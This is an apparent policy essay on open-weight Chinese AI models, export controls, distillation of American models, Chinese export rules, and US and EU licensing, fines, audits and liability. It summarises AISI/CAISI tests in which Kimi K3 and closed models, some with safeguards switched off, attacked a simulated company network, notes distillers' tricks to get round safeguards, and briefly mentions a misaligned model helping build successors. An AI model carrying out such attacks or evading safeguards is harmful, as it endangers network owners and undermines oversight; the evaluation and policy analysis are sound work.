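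Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a strong encryption program that went onto the internet for free in 1991 and soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters later exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign suppliers who faced no such limits. In January 2000 the government relented and let them export strong encryption in retail products after a technical review.

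Encryption is a good precedent for opponents of controls on AI models, at least for models whose weights are already public, but it is a weaker guide to future models. One programmer could write PGP on his own computer, while the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. A run of that size would keep 760 H100 chips busy for roughly two years. A frontier model also loses its edge within months, whereas a good cipher can stay secure for decades. A government may therefore be able to delay next year's models even if it can't recall the open models already released.

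Hardware is a much weaker barrier to running a model than to training one. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At a common level of compression, half a byte each, they fit in the memory of about 18 H100s. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many, and so could most universities.

### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how dangerous an open model has become. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the assessment in July, before Moonshot published the weights.

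They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome component that OpenAI also used to test Astra. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at cyber work, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

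The second test used the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had attacked in April. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

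The evaluators switched off the system safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do. The public versions run with these safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The figures therefore reflect raw ability and overstate the advantage an ordinary criminal would get from an American model. Someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may find K3 more useful, even though it is less capable at hacking.

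The test conditions and the small number of attempts make the one complete attack less alarming. As in the Mythos Preview test, the network had no defenders. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. Woodward and Rogoyski still conclude that autonomous attacks on weakly defended companies are no longer limited to a few closed models, which seems right.

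### How many months behind?

The size of the gap in months depends on what people compare. National Law Review cites CAISI estimates of eight and six months. The six-month estimate matches GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the lag between releases was about four months. The gap between Mythos Preview and K3 is shorter still on one narrow achievement, completing the simulated attack at least once.

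| Models compared | What the lag measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models, May 2026 | Distance from the frontier, as judged by CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, July 2026 | Overall ability, counted to CAISI's assessment | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | Overall ability, counted from release to release | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview | First complete run of the simulated attack, counted from announcement to release | Just over 3 months |

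The last row makes K3 look better than it is, because Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and its successors succeeded in more. Public dates also leave out the months when a closed developer has a model but hasn't announced it. But K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard in July, so there may have been hardly any lag in some commercial work.

AISI has separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the gap in cyber capabilities between open and closed models shrank during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is AISI's.

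The gap may have started growing again since the summer. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources. One source said the new limits on overseas computing could delay the model until 2027. Another expected Moonshot's Kimi K4 around mid-2027, and said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the company's usual time between major releases from six months to twelve or more. People close to these companies may want to make the American rules look harsh, though it is easy to check that Z.ai missed its release date.

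Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag of open models behind the frontier. Suppose each new open model is six months behind when it comes out. If a new one comes out every six months, the lag grows to twelve months just before each release and averages nine. If one comes out every twelve months, the lag peaks at eighteen months and averages twelve. The actual average is lower because several Chinese companies release models at different times.

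Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the gap to widen in the near term. He also thinks the pressure could later leave China's industry less exposed to foreign restrictions, as developers move to domestic chips.

### What six months of protection is worth

If open models trail closed ones by about six months, keeping a closed model away from hostile users delays them from getting similar capabilities by about six months. As with Project Glasswing, the delay helps only if defenders use that time.

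Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to the model can fix 1,000 a month. If an open model with the same skill arrives after six months, 4,000 flaws remain. If it arrives after three months, 7,000 remain. If the government also keeps the first model from defenders, all 10,000 remain when the open model arrives, and the control has only postponed the attacks. The June order came close to this mistake, since for two weeks it cut off the American institutions that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

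How much a control achieves also depends on the nearest uncontrolled substitute, which may not be an open model. An order against one American company achieves very little if another American company sells something similar, or if older models already have the skill in question. Anthropic made the second point about the flaws in Amazon's report.

A control can also gain more time than open models' current lag behind closed ones suggests. Some of open models' progress probably comes from copying closed models, which requires being able to query them. Keeping a model from the public for a few months may therefore delay its imitators too.

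### Are customers moving to Chinese models?

A control can send customers to foreign suppliers, and some evidence suggests many were already moving to them. According to National Law Review, by mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads and were the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

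OpenRouter's figures cover only customers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, and they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud. A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the others, 61% of the tokens would be only about 14% of the spending. Download counts don't reliably measure use either, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same model many times, while another company downloads it once and serves a million people. None of these figures shows how much of the shift came from American controls and how much from low prices.

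Some governments that wanted a model of their own have built it on Chinese models. Singapore's national SEA-LION project switched to Qwen as its base model, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen. But American models still underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distilling the closed models, which means training a "student" model on good answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, so o1 had to work out each answer only once. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages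 and used them to train one of Alibaba's models further.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does. Chan told VOA that it mainly affects post-training, the stage in which developers refine particular skills. It doesn't replace pretraining, the much larger computation that gives a model its basic abilities. Developers everywhere use distillation legitimately, and the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. Distillation could also weaken safety, because a student model can learn a skill from the teacher model's answers without getting the filters that the teacher's owner runs alongside the teacher.

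By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, and the NSA, CISA and FBI had made accusations of their own. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy and that Beijing was likely aware of it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the cost of the data the company got through distillation.

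Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, and according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign is a sign of unease about China's open models. Large-scale copying probably took place, although outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. It is far less clear how much the copying contributed to narrowing the gap between American and Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several.

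The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used it to accuse foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models' abilities, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* adds that he described coordinated use of proxy accounts and tricks to get round safeguards. He promised that the government would share intelligence about such campaigns with American developers and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable.

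A memorandum can't impose penalties by itself. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that, the day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced a bill to create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table".

On distillation, a developer's commercial interests mostly align with government policy, since Anthropic doesn't want to train its own competitors and the US government doesn't want Chinese developers to catch up. But distillers also bring in revenue until their accounts are closed. According to the agencies, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk.

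The defences seem to be having some effect. One of The Business Times's sources partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5. Another said that Moonshot had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If that is true, a developer that protects its own model shifts much of the distillation to less careful rivals.

### Checking who the customer is

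The agencies recommend that developers verify customers' identities more strictly and monitor how they use their accounts. An account that runs day and night, or a personal subscription with the traffic of a large company, probably doesn't belong to one person at a keyboard. But Chinese companies reach the models through resellers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide the country a request came from, so the developer sees only the middleman.

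Even when stricter checks work, customers have to hand over documents and wait, and some will go to a competitor that asks for less. The checks will also flag some honest customers. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose these were among 10 million accounts, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so more than four out of five flagged accounts would be honest.

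The agencies suggest that developers switch suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. This can work well against a real distiller, who may waste weeks on poor data. But a start-up flagged by mistake would pay the normal price for worse answers and wouldn't know to complain. A developer could limit the damage by downgrading only accounts that a person has reviewed.

Ownership is harder to check than identity. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely having ties to the Chinese military, but export law didn't forbid the sales. Google said its terms for Singapore ban distillation, and OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned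 companies where it can enforce its protections. Anthropic had stopped serving such customers the year before.

The same article compares the problem with commercial spyware, the software that governments buy to break into phones. In 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to add spyware to their common control list. Some countries never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and sellers set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council concludes that a list of forbidden companies and countries goes out of date as soon as somebody registers a new company. It recommends making resellers and business customers disclose their real owners, and tracking the people who run a restricted company when they move to a new one.

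Spyware sellers wanted to evade the controls and could move a small team to another country. Anthropic and OpenAI can't easily move their data centres and investors out of the United States, and they want controls on distillation to work. Ownership checks are therefore more likely to work for AI than they were for spyware, as long as all the large developers apply them, but they can't restrict a model that anyone can download.

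### Could Beijing stop its companies from publishing?

Most of the strong open models come from China, so Chinese policy strongly affects how long American controls stay useful. In mid-2026 China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

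A Chinese draft rule followed on 16 October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain abilities. Foreigners could still use such a model over the internet without a licence. This is nearly the reverse of the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using a hosted model. A month after the Chinese draft, BIS formally dropped its own control on weights.

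According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four, including K3, had passed the second. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would also pass the second. A developer could stay below that threshold by designing its next model with just under 2 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under American limits. The draft also exempts anything already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect.

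The draft would not ban open release. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, from Chinese state media, quotes the ministry's promise of "automatic licensing" for open-source work, under which a company registers and then goes ahead. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology, and the equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days. He expects publication to continue but says the ministry could later use the system to delay or block a release. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal similarly. Public comments closed on 15 November, and companies must register covered exports while they wait for the final version.

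Beijing has good reasons to leave the releases alone for now, because they win users abroad and help Chinese companies make up for having fewer chips. But the draft would prohibit the export of technology that generates malicious code above set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or government systems, and the promise of automatic licences doesn't extend to prohibited technology. K3 couldn't take full control of its target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If a successor can, Chinese officials will have to consider that foreign hackers could download it and use it against Chinese networks.

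## Which legal duties and penalties would change a company's calculation?

Before a company offers an AI service to the public in China, it must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In the United States, OpenAI or Anthropic can release a model without anyone's approval, and the government's review framework is voluntary. Congress could make companies get permission first. It could also fine them afterwards, make them pay their victims, or make it harder for them to hide what they know.

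### Permission before release

China's rules on generative AI date from 2023. By the end of 2025, companies had completed the required filing for more than 700 models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Each product must display its filing number, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. A company that skips the filing could lose the whole Chinese market, so it has little reason to do so just to launch a few weeks early.

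Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The number of filings supports them and suggests that review needn't limit the market to a few very large companies, although it leaves out any companies that gave up. But the Chinese assessment deals largely with content, including political content, so a model that passes may still be able to break into a company's network. The system didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, for example.

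Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a licence aimed at abilities of that kind. He published it on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's export order. The licence would work like Federal Aviation Administration certification, which an airliner's design needs before the plane can carry passengers. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This could be a federal agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk.

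The legislative proposal Anthropic published alongside the essay would also tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat violations, according to Quartz (2026).

A licence changes the release decision more directly than a fine does. The company earns nothing from the model until the model passes the required tests, so skipping a month of testing no longer gets it to market a month sooner. Its rivals have to pass the same tests, which removes much of the pressure to test less thoroughly.

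Licences also raise the concern that regulation protects large companies, especially if established developers help write the standards. A high threshold would partly address this by exempting start-ups that train smaller models. A start-up that can afford to train above the threshold could probably also afford the tests without putting its survival at risk.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers can't promise that the safeguards will stay on, so a fair test might well show that publishing a very capable model is more dangerous than hosting it. Regulators who blocked the release would then protect both the public and Anthropic's market.

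Licensing could also become a political weapon. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism and would limit the power to his four risks, but he doesn't explain how the safeguards would work. The worry is serious in the present political climate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly in November to bring back Jensen Huang, and that the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. An agency that decides which models can go on sale would need to publish its criteria, meet deadlines, give written reasons for its decisions and be subject to a court that could overrule it quickly.

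Even without a statute, the government would have some power over releases. Froman argues that officials will keep improvising with export controls and supply-chain designations unless a statute is passed. A licensing law could give the government narrower power than Commerce claimed in June, if Congress also stopped officials from using the older tools to get around it.

Amodei also warns, based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that a company that fixes its requirements in advance will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, and miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy much faster than Congress can amend a statute. An agency could update the tests by regulation, but it would need more discretion, which makes favouritism easier.

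### How large does a fine have to be?

The European Union lets developers of general-purpose AI models release them without prior approval, but can punish them later if they neglect their duties. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess risks, test the models by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

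The EU AI Act's best-known penalty, a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, applies to banned practices such as manipulative systems. For general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $60 billion is deciding whether to skip a month of legally required testing. (The company's figures are invented.) The new model will earn a fifth of that revenue, or $12 billion a year, so a month's delay costs about $1 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.8 billion. The fine deters the company only if the chance of receiving it, multiplied by $1.8 billion, is more than $1 billion, which requires a chance above about 56%.

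Few regulators catch more than half of all violations, and they seldom impose the maximum fine. If the company expects to pay half the maximum, $900 million, it does better to skip the tests even if it is certain to be caught. Delay also weakens the threat. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X €120 million under another digital law. If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, a $1.8 billion fine due in two years is worth about $1.5 billion today, and q has to exceed 67% for the fine to deter it.

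The example treats lost revenue as lost profit. If many customers kept paying for an older model during the delay, the delay might cost only $500 million, and a 28% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to outweigh that cost.

American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would allow $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, a single violation would have to last 1,000 days to cost the company in the example $1 billion.

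A power to suspend sales changes the result because it takes away the revenue the company hoped to gain by skipping the tests. If a regulator could take the model off the market worldwide for three months, the company would lose another $3 billion. The Commission can stop sales only in the EU. If a quarter of the model's revenue came from there, a three-month suspension would cost the company $750 million.

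| Penalty in the invented example | Cost to the company | Chance of the penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum, one violation | $1 million | Can't deter, even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act maximum, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | Can't deter, even if certain |
| Half the maximum EU fine | $900 million | Can't deter, even if certain |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.8 billion | 56% |
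| Maximum EU fine and three months' suspension in the EU | $2.55 billion | 39% |
| Maximum EU fine and three months' suspension worldwide | $4.8 billion | 21% |

A developer that cared only about money would treat most of the American penalties as a minor business expense. Even small fines may have some effect, though, because a public finding against a company can drive away customers and help victims who sue.

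Suspension hurts customers who did nothing wrong, as the June export order did. A regulator may hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals use, and the company will know this. Milder versions of suspension would be a smaller threat but a more believable one, because they would be easier to use. A regulator could stop the company from signing up new customers, or make it switch off the function in question and let an older model answer those requests.

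Companies might also respond to European penalties by releasing models late in Europe or not at all. Graylin and Rosenwasser blame over-regulation and scarce venture capital for Europe's shortage of frontier developers. But the shortage began before the AI Act, and the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to judge whether they deter companies.

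### Incident reports and audits

Fines and suspensions work only if a regulator finds out about violations. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would set the same 72-hour deadline and also require companies to tell the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

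The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. According to the California Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The law's provision on loss of control may therefore not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been injured. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover it, because it would count any loss of control over a frontier model.

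A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since it can't report what it hasn't found. Outside auditors can check whether the company looked. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, calls for annual safety audits by third parties.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. One would require a "large" developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework.

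"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face a stricter check, in which a licensed independent verification organisation judges at least every six months whether their precautions are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. In terms of the release formula, the verifier would count all of the harm, not just the small share the company bears, and would also count the benefits to users. The verifier would have to send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate over a draft that officials hadn't seen.

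In both cases the developer would choose and pay the auditor. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result, and bars yearly auditors from holding a financial stake in the developer. But an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

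There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

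Under the FRONTIER Act's partial substitute, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a reason not to be lenient, but the penalty applies only after a failure comes to light. Congress could go further by collecting a levy from developers and letting the Commerce Department assign the verifiers. Assignment wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because the pool of qualified people is small and many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect.

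California's proposed AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Another California bill, SB 813, would have state-approved private bodies certify developers that meet their standards. An early version of SB 813 also gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but it could also lower the damages they expect to pay, so it would make the public safer only if the certifiers were strict.

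### Protecting people who speak up

Employees often know about a skipped test long before an auditor does. SB 53 protects employees who report violations or specific, substantial dangers to public safety. Anthropic cited this protection as one of its reasons for supporting the bill.

In the deterrence example, whistleblowers raise q. Suppose inspections alone give a 20% chance that the company receives the maximum fine, and an employee's report gives an independent 45% chance. The total chance of the fine is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.55, or 56%, which is about the probability needed for the maximum EU fine to deter the company. Protecting employees costs the government much less than hiring enough inspectors to get the same result.

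Whistleblower protection has gaps. Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its protection, although companies often hire outside specialists to attack their models before release. The law can forbid a company from dismissing an employee who speaks up, but it can't make other companies hire them. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares also loses money if their report delays the product. Rewards could make up for some of these losses. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and 10% of a $1.8 billion fine would be $180 million.

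Companies can reasonably object that an employee may be mistaken or may reveal trade secrets. A confidential channel to a regulator answers much of this objection, because officials can investigate before anything becomes public. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident to the Commerce Department confidentially. But it would require officials to review only the reports that developers send, so they could ignore reports from anyone else, including employees.

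### Liability and insurance

Damages paid to victims raise b, the company's share of the harm. In most negligence cases, the victim has to show that the company was careless and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm.

The EU is moving to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers people who are injured or lose property or data, but a company that loses a week's sales to an AI-assisted attack can't claim under it. The EU withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025.

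The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so courts are deciding liability case by case. Florida has sued OpenAI over what it calls a defective product. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that courts have been rejecting chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Liability is flexible because nobody has to predict the danger in advance. It works badly when victims can't trace the harm to the company or the company can't pay for it. In the earlier release example, the company wouldn't release the model if courts made it pay for all the harm. But a company worth $50 billion can pay at most $50 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, its expected cost is at most $500 million, which is less than the $1 billion it gains, so it still releases the model.

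Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for part of the risk in advance. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim has a reason to inspect the company's precautions and charge careless customers more. SB 53 and the AI Act don't require developers to buy such insurance, but American law requires nuclear operators to. Each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at about that amount.

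Insurers know much less about frontier models than about reactors, and one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, so insurers would probably set a fairly low limit on coverage. With a limit of $20 billion, a 1% chance of disaster implies a premium of about $200 million before the insurer's costs and profit. If three more months of testing halved the risk, the company would save $100 million in premiums, but in the earlier example the same testing was worth $2.5 billion to society as a whole. Insurance seems more useful for frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, than for the disasters that worry governments most.

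### Regulating the company or the model

Each of these duties needs a rule about whom it covers. Many proposals base that rule on the amount of computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for covering large developers as companies instead. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

Some argue that the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to its danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required audited safeguards and the ability to shut a model down. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation after a user asks a question. A smaller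 version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Even counting the computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They also ask what happens if a covered model designs a more efficient one that falls below the limit. Companies could choose the answers that keep them just under the limit. A rule based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

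A company's spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly. In the sample text, the rules apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Regulators can examine everything a covered company does that creates risk, including how it guards its technical secrets, vets its staff and uses models it does not sell.

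The best argument for this approach is that a regulator that can look only at finished products would miss internal use, as in the Hugging Face incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan give other examples, such as a company that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, or a misaligned model that helps to build its successors.

A company might try to escape these duties by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Tax, banking and labour law already deal with similar tactics by treating companies under common control as one. Regulators would also easily notice such a split, because there are only five to ten American developers at the frontier.

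The more serious objection is that small companies may soon be able to build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach wouldn't be enough then, and that they have no very good answer. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of danger will probably appear at those companies first. This seems right, but entity rules, like export controls, do little about a capable model that anyone can download.

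The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and add heavier duties according to the developer's revenue and spending. It would also cover developers' internal use of their models, and large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from that use about every three months.

The bill's mix of thresholds leaves some gaps. The heavier duties apply only to companies that pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on AI but had almost no sales would escape them. Such a laboratory might use its best models only internally, where outsiders have the least view of them. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train. The bill wouldn't have covered Kimi K3 or any other Chinese model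 released by late October, because none had reached 10²⁶ operations.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A company's calculation also depends on whether the strictest law that applies to it will stay in force. The technology industry wants a single national standard, and the Trump administration has tried several ways to weaken state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
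| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress hasn't passed one |
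| 4 June 2026 | Draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI | Its sponsors split the draft into 11 bills |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat conflicting state laws as overridden | Opened for public comment |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with limits on new state duties for developers | A sponsor is rewriting the limits |

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) covers the two failures in Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers most of the later attempts. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may lead a state to change one. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker version before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and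 Elon Musk's xAI.

The June draft combined the freeze with duties for developers earning more than $500 million a year. Both the freeze and the audit and disclosure duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the draft would have made the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. At a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

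Companies complain that differing state laws are expensive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding them would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the trade group assumed rather than measured. The cost argument is also weakest for frontier developers, because there are few of them, they can afford lawyers, and they could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

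Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said on 19 November that the revised bill would set only a minimum and let states keep stricter laws. Her office hadn't published the new text by the end of the month. Any bill not enacted before January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

### Which rules did the developers support?

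Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and it supports a safety bill in Massachusetts that OpenAI opposes. OpenAI doesn't object to every legal duty, though. Its executives told Massachusetts legislators to consider annual outside audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

This support has cost developers fairly little revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Such a law can still be useful, because it stops a company from quietly dropping those practices when money is short, and it binds rivals that never adopted them.

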